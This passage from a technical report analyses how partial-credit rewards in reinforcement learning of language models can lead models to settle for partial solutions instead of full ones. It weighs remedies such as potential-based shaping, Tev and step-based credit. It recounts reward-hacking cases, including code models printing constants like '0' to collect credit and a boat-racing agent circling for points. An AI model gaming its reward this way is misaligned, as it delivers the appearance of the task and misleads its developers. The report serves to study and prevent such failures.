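The reward and the share of full solutions can fall together for several reasons, including optimizer noise. Some *Agnostics* runs made the model worse when the learning rate decreased linearly, but none did with a cosine schedule. Three Lua runs with identical settings scored 19.9%, 21.6% and 23.0% on the same benchmark, so a drop of two or three points may be noise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also push a model toward an option with a lower average reward, so RLOO is the safer choice for this test.

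The model may also forget abilities it had before training. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on language agents, found that unwanted changes in a model's abilities accumulated in the later updates and that stopping early partly remedied this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced a small model's language consistency to zero. Adding a reward term for the language fixed this without lowering accuracy. A control run with a binary reward, using the same starting model and settings, helps to detect such problems. The binary reward gives no credit for partial solutions, so if full solutions become rarer in the control run too, the partial credit is probably not the cause.

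A model could also keep attempting full solutions for a long time because training changes it slowly, even if settling would earn more reward. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks toward zero as any one outcome, including success, becomes almost certain. Similarly, if the starting model attempts a full solution in nearly every rollout, training has hardly any settled outputs for comparison. In the two-parameter model from the discussion of stalling, the log-odds of attempting change 25 times more slowly if the policy attempts in 99% of rollouts than if it attempts in 50%. It is therefore better to start from a copy that attempts in about half of its rollouts, which the developers can get by fine-tuning on a mix of full and settled outputs.

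A KL penalty can also hide misweighting. Many training programs use the starting model as the reference, so the new run would penalize the model for moving away from full solutions. In the earlier example with s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best policy wrote about 67 partial solutions for every full one. If the reference is instead a solver that writes nine full solutions for every partial one, the best policy writes about 1,300 full solutions for every partial one. The test therefore has to use the original reference model, or no KL penalty if the original run had none.

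### Published runs that come close

Arora and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the training method instead of the starting model. A full solution earned 1, a safe fallback earned a credit c, and an error earned 0. One of their tasks was Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player uncovers squares without hitting a mine. The fallback there was avoiding every mine but not finishing in time.

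With c = 0.5, RLOO trained the model to take the fallback every time, for an average reward of 0.5. The paper's method, which maximizes the logarithms of outcome probabilities instead of the expected reward, produced a model that solved 77.4% of the held-out puzzles, made an error in 6.0%, and took the fallback in the remaining 16.6%. Under the same reward, that model would average 0.774 + 0.5 × 0.166 = 0.857. A third model, trained without any credit for the fallback, would average 0.75. Both averages are far above 0.5, so the RLOO run ended in a genuine local optimum.

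The paper also describes a small network trained with RLOO to walk through mazes. The network could always reach the goal in principle, but a safe square was much easier to reach. When the safe square earned a credit of 0.1, the network almost stopped going there. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more, it always went to the safe square. According to the paper, RLOO learned something useful only if the credit was below the policy's current success rate. This agrees with the break-even formula, since p* equals c if errors earn nothing. The credit at which a run collapses is therefore evidence about p0, not about p_max.

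Li and colleagues did something like the reverse of the start-from-a-solver test, training with the pass-rate reward for 256 updates and then with the binary reward for the remaining 512. This run solved 40.6% of test problems with a single sample and 57.8% with 16 samples, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% for the run that used the binary reward throughout. Any settling during the first 256 updates was evidently reversible. But because the reward changed, we can't tell from this run whether the model would have kept solving the problems under the pass-rate reward.

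Some evidence also suggests that the starting point matters. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning that began from the base model or an early checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning raised the reward while success stagnated or stayed low. The paper calls this reward hacking and describes supervised fine-tuning as a safe starting point. Dependence on the starting point would fit a local optimum better than misweighted partial credit, but telling them apart would require comparing the average rewards reached from different starting points.

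### The *Agnostics* experiment

*Agnostics*, published in August 2025, has nearly all the numbers needed to diagnose its models that settled for the 0.2 credit by printing constants such as "0". The scores below count only programs that passed every test:

| Lua model | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Without partial credit | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 18.57% | 13.33% |
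| With partial credit, run 2 | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The difference on LiveCodeBench may be mostly due to chance. The paper lists 16 Lua runs without partial credit, some with other temperatures or group sizes. Their scores range from 19.4% to 23.0%, and the comparison model in the table has the highest. The difference on Codeforces is much larger, although that test has only 105 problems.

Printing "0" gives s = 0.2. If half of all failed attempts crash, as assumed earlier, b is 0.1 and the break-even probability is 0.11. Before training, the model solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, so on problems like these an average attempt would at first have received about the same reward as printing "0".

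Under this assumption, the comparison model would average 0.32 on the Codeforces problems, about as much as the partial-credit models could have earned, so the average rewards alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

The size of the drop is more informative. With b = 0.1, giving up earns more reward than attempting only on problems where attempts would succeed less than 11.1% of the time. Even if every problem were like this, giving up on all of them would lower the score by less than 11.1 percentage points. Run 1 scored 11.4 points lower than the comparison model, which exceeds this limit. Run 2 scored 9.1 points lower, and for misweighting to explain this, at least 82% of the problems would have to be below the threshold, most of them only just. It is more likely that the models also gave up on problems where attempts would have earned more reward, which is a local optimum. The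 argument would be weaker if the comparison model was lucky on Codeforces too.

The conclusion also depends on b. If nearly all of the comparison model's failed programs crashed, the averages would be evidence of misweighting, so counting the crashes would narrow down the answer. The project has released its models and training code, so others could also continue training the comparison model with the 0.2 credit and see whether it starts printing constants.

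### Different verdicts within one training set

To see how much it matters that verdicts differ between problems, suppose that a training set contains equal numbers of three kinds of problems, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.1 as above:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current success probability p0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Attainable success probability p_max | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| An attempt pays now | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.640 |
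| An attempt could pay | 0.145 | 0.460 | 0.955 |
| Settling pays | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Verdict | misweighted credit | settling is a trap | attempts already pay |

If the model reached its attainable success rate on every problem, it would solve 46.7% of them. The policy with the highest reward doesn't try to solve the hard problems, and it solves 45% overall. A model that also doesn't try to solve the medium problems solves only 31.7%, and its average reward is 0.452 instead of 0.538. In this example, misweighting lowers the solve rate by 1.7 percentage points, and the local optimum lowers it by another 13.3.

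Attempts increase expected reward only on the easy problems, and an average over the whole set would hide this. The average p0 is 0.21, well above the break-even probability of 0.11, so nothing would seem wrong.

Arora and colleagues' mathematics experiment may be an example of such a mixture. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" 0.4 and a wrong answer 0. RLOO trained a small model to abstain on every training problem, for an average reward of 0.4. With the paper's own method, the model answered correctly 21% of the time, abstained 58% of the time and was wrong 21% of the time, for an average reward of 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.442. Half of its answers were correct, more than the 40% needed to match the reward for abstaining. Answering therefore earned more than abstaining on the problems it attempted, so the model that always abstained had missed a better policy. On many of the other problems,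 abstaining may well have been the best choice.

Developers can't run the whole procedure for each of thousands of problems, but they can sort the problems by how often a comparison model solves them. Twenty samples per problem are enough for a rough grouping. If the break-even probability is 0.11, a problem with a true success rate of 40% would have a measured rate below that threshold only 0.4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate above it about 8% of the time. Developers should therefore draw more samples for problems near the threshold.

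The verdicts can also change during training. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more, and that their behavior sometimes changed suddenly once they passed a certain level of ability. As a language model improves, it may find partial solutions that score higher, which raises s, while its attempts also become more successful. Developers therefore need to measure s, b and p0 again at later checkpoints.

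## Remedies when the reward favors settling

When partial credit is misweighted, more exploration can't stop the model from settling. Take the earlier example, in which settling earns 0.5, a failed attempt earns 0.2, and practice can raise the success probability from 5% to at most 30%. Even at 30%, an attempt earns only 0.44 on average. Suppose the developers raise the sampling temperature or prompt the model for attempts, and it finds plenty of full solutions. With a baseline near 0.5, ten attempts include three successes with an advantage of +0.5 each and seven failures with an advantage of −0.3 each. The sum is −0.6, so training makes attempts rarer even though it reinforces every full solution.

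More exploration can even speed up the return to settling, because training changes the share of attempts faster when attempts and settled outputs are both common. A bonus of more than 0.06 for every attempt would give attempting a higher average reward than settling, but that changes the reward, and the model would go back to settling once the developers removed the bonus.

### Changing what each outcome earns

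If a full solution earns R instead of 1, the break-even probability becomes

$$p^* = \frac{s-b}{R-b}.$$

Developers can therefore lower p* by reducing s, raising R, or raising b. The table shows how far they would have to change each number on its own, starting from s = 0.5, b = 0.2 and R = 1, where p* is 0.375.

| Change | So that attempts pay at the attainable 30% | So that attempts pay at the current 5% |
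|---|---|---|
| Lower the reward for settling, s | below 0.44 | below 0.24 |
| Raise the reward for full solutions, R | above 1.2 | above 6.2 |
| Raise the fallback credit, b | above 0.286 | above 0.474 |

A change that meets only the 30% condition removes the misweighting, but the model may still not learn to attempt full solutions. Attempts would get more reward than settling after enough practice, but they get less today, so the model could now be in a genuine local optimum. Meeting the 5% condition avoids this but requires a much larger change.

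Lowering s alone is often hard because the same tests grade settled outputs and failed attempts. In the ten-test problem, the easy program passes eight tests and a faulty efficient program passes two, so the break-even probability is 75%. The developers could give more weight to the two tests with large grids, which only the efficient program passes in time. If these count for 0.3 each and the other eight for 0.05 each, the easy program earns 0.4. A faulty efficient program that passes two of the small tests earns 0.1, and the break-even probability drops to 33%.

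The simplest change is to multiply all partial credit by the same factor. This has the same effect on p* as dividing R, the reward for a full solution, by that factor. For example, multiplying partial credit by 0.16 is equivalent to raising R to about 6.2. The two changes differ only if the reward also contains penalties. Raising R makes a KL or length penalty smaller relative to R, but cutting partial credit doesn't.

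Partial credit can also be set too low. If a half-finished result is worth half as much to users as a full one, and attempts at the full one never succeed more than 30% of the time, developers should want the model to settle. Cutting the credit enough to stop this would train the model to take bad gambles.

A grader can raise b by letting a failed attempt keep the credit that the model has already earned. It can score the best version an agent saved during a run instead of the last one, or accept several programs for a problem and count the highest score. Then b is at least s for any model that produces the safe version first, and the break-even probability is zero. By contrast, under the *Agnostics* reward, an honest attempt that crashed did not get even the 0.2 that printing "0" would have earned.

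Even with b = s, a length penalty can make an attempt worth less than settling. If both are 0.5 and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens, an attempt that takes 10,000 extra tokens needs a 20% chance of success to break even. Developers should also avoid giving credit just because an output looks like an attempt. Otherwise, a model could learn to settle for programs that have the outline of an efficient solution but no chance of working.

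Raising b until it equals s also avoids the distortion that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes when attempts are rare. Developers who want to lower s instead should first remove the division, since it can cancel the effect of lowering s.

### Credit that a model can collect repeatedly

None of these changes is reliable if the model can collect the same credit any number of times, because settling can then earn more than a full solution.

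The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People usually try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

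OpenAI also reports that this score was higher than an agent could get by completing the course normally. Because this compares the two behaviors under the reward used in training, it shows that the agent hadn't overlooked a policy with a higher reward. Finding the finish line would therefore not have changed its behavior for long. DeepMind (2020) likewise says that the points for targets changed which policy was best.

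The usual repair is to reward each target only once. Suppose that finishing a boat race earns 1 and each of three targets in a lagoon earns 0.05. A lap around the targets then earns 0.15, and seven laps earn 1.05, more than finishing. If each target counts once, circling the lagoon earns at most 0.15. A boat that collects the three targets on its way to the finish keeps that 0.15 even if it doesn't finish, so the break-even probability for continuing the race is zero.

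Under the same rule, a language model should get credit only once for passing the same test, and it shouldn't get credit each time it repairs a file it broke. A cap on total partial credit is cruder but easier to enforce, and it also limits the reward from repetitions that the developers did not foresee.

### Removing the penalty responsible

Sometimes the partial credit is reasonable, but a penalty gives settling the higher expected reward. In the earlier example, where an attempt takes 12,000 tokens and settling takes 2,000, removing the length penalty of 0.03 per thousand tokens lowers the break-even probability of success from 0.75 to 0.375. Attempting then has a higher expected reward than settling if attempts can reach a success rate of, say, 60%.

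Developers who need to limit length can penalize only the excess. According to Yang and colleagues, the training method DAPO penalizes a response only when it exceeds a set length, and the penalty increases gradually from there. If the threshold is above the 12,000 tokens that an attempt takes in this example, attempts incur no penalty and p* stays at 0.375.

Discounting can have the same effect as a length penalty. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor below 1 shrinks a reward at the end of a response more as the response gets longer, and they suggest studying this as a lightweight way to control length. This is safe only if the factor is extremely close to 1. With a factor of 0.99999 per token, the 10,000 extra tokens reduce the reward for an attempt by about 10% relative to settling, and the break-even probability rises from 0.375 to 0.44. With 0.9999, they reduce it by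 63%, and settling has the higher expected reward even if every attempt succeeds.

For a KL penalty, the remedy is a lower β or a reference model that writes full solutions more often.

### Taking credit back when progress is lost

Instead of capping credit, a designer can subtract it when the model loses the progress that earned it. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the problem this addresses with the example of a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions toward a goal with a reward of 100. Each step has a reward of -1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. The bicycle can repeat this forever and collect more than it would by reaching the goal.

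This happened in an experiment that Klassen quotes from a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

The repair is to subtract 3 for every step back. Going forward and back then costs 2, as it did without the extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this idea and traced several well-known failures of added rewards to its absence. The designer assigns every state x a number Φ(x), the *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. A step from x to x′ earns the additional reward

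$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x),$$

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. In the bicycle example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

Language-model training usually has γ = 1. If a rollout passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_T, the additional rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Phi(x_t)-\Phi(x_{t-1})\right] = \Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_0).$$

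The sum *telescopes* because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last and the first. The sum over a loop is therefore zero, since a loop ends where it began.

All rollouts of a prompt start from the same state x₀. If they also end with the same potential, the additional rewards add the same constant to every rollout's total reward. Every policy's expected reward then shifts by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The standard final potential is zero, but any fixed value works, and in the bicycle example it is 9.

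The proof Klassen presents also covers γ below 1 and problems in which chance affects the next state. It starts from the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(x) from both sides and regrouping the terms gives the Bellman equation of the problem with the additional rewards. The values of all actions in state x therefore fall by the same amount, Φ(x), so their ranking doesn't change.

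### Why this leaves no signal in failing groups

The property that preserves the best policy also makes the method nearly useless when every attempt fails, which is when developers want partial credit. An agent that completes 90% of a task and stops earns 0.9 along the way, then loses 0.9 at the end because the final potential is zero. An agent that completes 20% earns 0.2 and loses 0.2. Both totals are zero, as with the binary reward. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, their totals are equal, and GRPO gets no signal from them.

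Giving each turn its own advantage doesn't solve the problem. The additional rewards from turn t onward add up to −Φ(x_{t−1}), the negative of the potential of the state before that turn. This sum is fixed before the model acts, so it works like a baseline. It can change the noise in the updates, but on average it doesn't push the model toward turns that make progress. Potential-based shaping is more useful for agents that update an estimate of future reward after every step, such as the one in Jueng's gridworld, because the additional rewards affect these estimates right away.

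Partial credit can distinguish between failed rollouts only if some of it remains when they end, but then it can also change which policy is best. Developers can still control how large this change may become.

### Keeping a small part of the credit

Hu and colleagues keep the final potential but give it a small weight. Their reward for a rollout that ends in state x_T is

$$1[\text{pass}] + \lambda\,\Phi(x_T), \qquad \lambda = 0.25,$$

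where 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits its work and a strict checker accepts it, and 0 otherwise. Φ measures progress from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when the checker would accept the files. A pass therefore earns 1.25, and a failure earns at most 0.25.

| Outcome | Progress | Binary reward | Shaped, final potential zero | Tev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, submitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
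| Complete work, not submitted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Safe partial solution | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Failed attempt | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Dividing everything by 1.25 gives an ordinary reward in which partial credit never exceeds 0.2. Tev is therefore one way to lower s, and its cap applies to every partial solution, including ones the developers did not think of.

The training program rewards each turn with 0.25 times the change in progress and adds 1 to the last turn's reward for a pass. If the agent overwrites a correct table with a corrupted one, that turn earns a negative reward. The agent can't gain anything by damaging a table and then repairing it, because the two changes in progress cancel out when the rewards are summed.

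Since every pass earns more than every failure, a policy that always produces the same result can't gain by giving up a pass for partial progress. For policies that sometimes fail, Hu and colleagues derive the bound of 20 percentage points mentioned earlier. A policy that passes with probability p and whose failures reach an average progress of Φ̄ has the expected reward

$$p\,(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\,\lambda\,\bar\Phi.$$

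Take two policies with pass probabilities p₁ < p₂. The reward favors the less successful one most strongly if its failures are almost complete (Φ̄₁ = 1) and the failures of the other achieve nothing (Φ̄₂ = 0). Even then, it can come out ahead only if

$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda\,(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda} \le \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} = 0.2.$$

The gap in pass rates shrinks as the less successful policy improves. If that policy passes half the time, the other can pass at most 10 percentage points more often and still earn less reward.

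A safe output at 90% progress shows how this works in practice. It never passes and earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. An attempt that earns nothing unless it passes is worth 1.25p, so the two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{0.225}{1.25} = 0.18,$$

just inside the bound of 0.2. An attempt that succeeds 15% of the time would earn 0.1875, so the reward would still favor the output that never passes. If the progress score were the whole reward, the attempt would need a success rate of 90%.

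Assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing is pessimistic for these tasks, because the agent builds up its work in files and usually keeps most of it. In the data-warehouse task, some rollouts ended with progress of 0.69 and others with 0.90. If a failed attempt ends at 0.69 and settling ends at 0.90, the break-even probability is only about 5%.

The bound also implies that λ must be below p_max/(1 − p_max) to guarantee that attempts at their best earn more than any kind of settling. A weight of 0.25 is therefore safe if attempts can reach a success rate of 20%, but if they can only reach 10%, λ should be below 0.11. Hu and colleagues didn't tune λ, and they put the success rate of untrained open models on long tasks at roughly 10% or lower. At the start of training, an agent that risks losing its earlier work may therefore still earn more by settling.

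### Results with Tev

Hu and colleagues trained models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters on up to 1,170 synthetic tasks, such as repairing a corrupted data warehouse. They tested both on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five runs per task. The larger model's rate of full solutions rose from 12% to 16%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 17% to 28%. On subsets of two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the rate of full solutions rose from 9% to 14% and from 4% to 10%. If the partial credit taught the model to stop at partial solutions, the effect was evidently too small to outweigh what else it learned.

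A comparison with a binary reward on the same tasks is available only for the smaller model:

| 9-billion-parameter model | Average score | Fully solved, per run | Solved at least once in five runs | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Binary reward | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Progress score paid anew every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Tev | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

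With 18 tasks, the difference between 6% and 11% is a single task, so it is still uncertain whether Tev leads to more full solutions than the binary reward. The table better supports the claim that Tev reduces the computation needed for training, since the binary reward required almost twice as much per update. The average score is also higher with partial credit, but that score counts incomplete work.

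The variant that gives the progress score again every turn resembles the boat race. It rewards an agent for being in an advanced state rather than for reaching it, so the agent can keep collecting credit without making further progress. Its runs were longer, and more of them hit the token limit before the agent submitted anything.

### Crediting steps that a solution made unnecessary

Grading by a list of intermediate steps can also give too little credit to a full solution that takes an unexpected route. Suppose a reference solution to a mathematics problem has ten steps, including the final answer, and the grader awards one point for each. A model that follows the reference but gets the final answer wrong receives nine points. If another model finds a shorter proof, it might reach the right answer but include only three of the other steps, and its four points would be less than half the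 score of the failed attempt.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) solve this by crediting steps that later ones have made unnecessary. They represent the reference solution as a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. A step counts as reached if the model has derived it or has reached everything that depends on it. Since every step is a prerequisite of the final answer, a correct answer earns all ten points, whatever route the model took.

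The reward for each part of an output is the number of steps it adds, so the rewards telescope, as in Tev, to the number of steps reached by the end. Unlike progress in Tev, this count never falls, because a bad later argument doesn't erase a lemma that the model has already proved, and so a failed attempt keeps the credit for the steps it reached.

Fu and colleagues prove that this reward has the same optimal policies as a binary reward if some policy reaches the final answer with probability 1. No policy can average more than the maximum number of points, and a policy averages the maximum only if it always reaches the answer. The optimal policies under either reward are therefore the ones that always succeed.

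In this report's terms, the proof assumes that p_max is 1, which a model with limited capacity may not reach on a large training set. If attempts stay risky, the reward can still favor settling. For example, if a safe output reaches nine of ten steps (s = 0.9) and a failed attempt at a different method reaches two (b = 0.2), the attempt has to succeed 87.5% of the time to match the safe output's average reward. With the same progress scores, Tev's weighting would require only 14.6%, because it adds a separate reward for passing. Developers could combine the two approaches by crediting obsolete steps and giving extra reward for the final answer.

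The length limit can also break the assumption. Fu and colleagues note that if the limit is too short for a full solution, the best policy is to make as much partial progress as possible. Settling is then optimal during training, whatever the credit sizes are. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 16 tries each, with limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and tested it with 16,000. The model trained with the shorter limit did better on the test, even though the untrained model never succeeded within that limit. The model trained with 8,000 tokens had learned to write short outputs and guess the answer early, presumably because it was under pressure to finish. Evidently, partial progress in training can lead to full solutions later if the model is given a higher token limit.

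### Results with Progressive Point Matching

The clearest gains are on GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems with an adjustable number of steps. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 400 million tokens with each reward, using another language model to judge which steps an output had reached:

| Success rate | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
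| Binary reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Step credit, one total per output | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Step credit, separate for each quarter of the output | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Partial credit makes little difference on the short problems, where another method, which rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more likely, reached 82.8%. It matters much more on the long problems, and at 24 steps only the version with separate credit for each quarter of the output clearly helped. The paper's theory predicts this kind of pattern. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of a binary-reward update shrinks roughly as p^{n/2}. For p = 0.8, this factor is 0.41 at 8 steps and 0.07 at 24.

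Results on ordinary mathematics problems are less consistent. With one sample per problem, the model trained with step credit solved 25.8% of the training problems, compared with 20.3% for GRPO with a binary reward. On held-out problems from the same dataset, the rates were 45.9% and 44.1%. On competition problems, step credit did better than GRPO on HMMT 2025 (37.9% vs. 35.4%) but worse on AIME 2025 (53.5% vs. 56.0%).

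These experiments show that a model can learn from credit for intermediate steps while, on most tests, producing full solutions at least as often as before. They don't show that the method repairs misweighted credit, because none of them started with a reward that had made a model settle for partial solutions. To test that, developers would have to start with such a reward, add the credit for obsolete steps or increase the reward for passing, and check whether a model that already solves the problems still drifts toward partial solutions.

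## Checking whether partial scores lead toward full solutions

Even if full solutions have the highest expected reward, partial credit helps a model reach them only if raising the partial score also makes full solutions more likely. In the grid problem, a model can raise its score from 0.2 to 0.8 by replacing a faulty efficient program with the easy one, but the easy program doesn't lead to a full solution. Developers can check for this with either of two methods that Li and colleagues used: comparing a run with partial credit to one with a binary reward, or measuring whether individual updates make a known full solution more likely.

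### Pass-rate and binary rewards compared

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO. All runs sampled 16 rollouts per problem and used no KL penalty, and the two runs in each pair differed only in their reward. The table shows the percentage of 403 test problems that each trained model solved with one sample and with at least one of 16 samples.

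| Model and method | One sample, binary | One sample, pass rate | 16 samples, binary | 16 samples, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main comparison, which trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the run with pass-rate rewards learned faster at first, but the run with binary rewards caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the advantages of partial solutions while full solutions are scarce.

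With 16 samples, the binary reward was ahead in all four comparisons, by about two percentage points. This could mean that the pass-rate reward makes a model slightly less likely to find rare solutions, but the evidence is weak. In the main comparison, only the binary-trained model solved 15 of the test problems, and only the pass-rate-trained model solved another 8. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The four comparisons also use the same test problems, so their results aren't independent.

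The two main runs agreed on 97% of the 3,521 training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774, which leaves 97 that only one of them solved. Much of this agreement probably comes from problems that are easy or out of reach for this model under any reward. Still, if the pass-rate reward had made the model settle for partial solutions on many problems, the pass-rate run would have solved noticeably fewer than the binary run. In these experiments, partial credit neither hurt nor helped much.

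Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first, which gave more weight to harder tests, solved 40.4% of the test problems with one sample and 55.3% with 16, no better than the plain pass rate. The second was the two-stage run described earlier, which matched the binary run by the end. A similar schedule has worked on synthetic tasks, so this result doesn't rule out two-stage training in general. The comparison covers only competitive programming in Python, and the researchers didn't tune the training settings separately for each reward.

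Developers of other models have found small differences in both directions. In *Magistral* (2025), training with a pass-rate reward discarded three times less data, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench after 250 steps. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the pass-rate reward led to a higher score on a version of the same benchmark, 61.0 to 59.2.

### Measuring the direction of an update

The pass-rate reward did provide plenty of feedback. Leaving out groups in which all rewards were equal, 77.5% of groups contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of rollouts in these groups had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the resulting updates pointed toward full solutions:

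1. They took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward and selected problems for which none of the 16 rollouts was a full solution.
2. They sampled programs from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept the 392 problems for which it produced a program that passed every test. This program served as the reference solution. The model never trained on it.
3. They recorded the logarithm of the probability that the checkpoint gives to the reference solution.
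4. They made one small update using the 16 rollouts and their GRPO advantages, and recorded the log-probability again.

For a small step size η, the change in the log-probability of the reference solution y* is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\,k_i, \qquad k_i = \langle \nabla \log \pi(y_i),\ \nabla \log \pi(y^*)\rangle.$$

The number k_i measures how much reinforcing rollout i also raises the probability of the reference solution, much like the similarity between outputs in Shang and colleagues' theory. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if k_i is the same for every rollout, the update doesn't change the reference solution's probability. That probability rises only if higher-scoring rollouts tend to have a higher k_i.

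In the earlier group of eight, six easy programs had an advantage of 0.15 each and two faulty efficient programs had −0.45 each. Suppose the reference solution is a correct efficient program, and k_i is 1 for the easy programs and 3 for the faulty efficient ones. The sum is then 6 × 0.15 × 1 − 2 × 0.45 × 3 = −1.8, so the update makes the full solution less likely. If the two values of k_i were swapped, the sum would be +1.8.

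The changes in the reference solution's log-probability clustered around zero. As a control, Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the reference solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The log-probability then rose noticeably more with either reward. This confirms that the probe can detect progress, although progress is easy in the control because the added program is nearly the same as the reference. Without a full solution in the group, the pass-rate reward still produces an update, but on average that update does little to make the reference solution more likely.

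In a second probe, Li and colleagues used one rollout at a time. In many of the 20 groups they picked at random, some rollouts raised the probability of the reference solution and others lowered it, so their effects partly canceled out.

The probe measures the effect of a single step, so it can miss benefits that take many updates to appear. Practice at partial solutions might first teach a model to read the input correctly and only later make full solutions more likely. The faster early learning with GRPO would be consistent with this. The probe also follows only one reference solution per problem. Most problems have many correct programs, and an update could make some of them more likely without changing the reference's probability. Developers who run this probe on their own reward could use several references with different approaches and repeat it at later checkpoints.

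### Which failed programs get the higher score

To find out why the effects canceled, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference solution. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small correction would probably fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on special cases that fit the tests, or was too slow.

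Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs among their rollouts. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. One example is the easy program for the grid problem, which outscored a program that took a more useful approach but contained a logical error. In the other 202 problems, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The pass rate is therefore an unreliable guide to which programs are helpful, but it isn't systematically wrong.

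In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage and at least one helpful program had a negative one. This percentage makes the errors look more common than they are, because a problem counts even if only two of its 16 rollouts, one of each kind, have the wrong sign. Suppose a group has eight helpful and eight harmful programs, and each program's advantage has a 70% chance of having the right sign. If the signs were independent, the chance of at least one error of each kind would be (1 − 0.7⁸)² = 89%, even though most of the advantages would have the right sign. The total effect of the group's update is a better measure.

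The count also depends on which model assigns the labels and what instructions it gets. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of problems with wrong signs of both kinds fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the instructions. With DeepSeek-R1, it was 21.7% when the instructions required strong evidence for labeling a program harmful. The share of problems in which the best harmful program outscored the best helpful one was more stable, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4% across all combinations of judge and instructions.

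### Why adding up tests favors the easy ones

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of pass-rate rewards to the large number of easy tests. They sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for programming problems from the TACO dataset, and counted a test as easy if over 80% of the programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy before training. Two other datasets gave similar figures, and many tests of medium difficulty became easy during training.

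If test j has weight w_j and a share ρ_j of the sampled programs pass it, a program's advantage is

$$A = \sum_j w_j\,(\text{pass}_j - \rho_j),$$

where pass_j is 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it fails. A test that every program passes has no effect, because pass_j and ρ_j are both 1. The trouble comes from tests that most programs pass and a few fail. There can be so many of these that failing a group of them outweighs progress on the few hard tests.

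Wang and colleagues propose a method called VeRPO that corrects for both the difficulty and the number of similar tests. The weight of a test is

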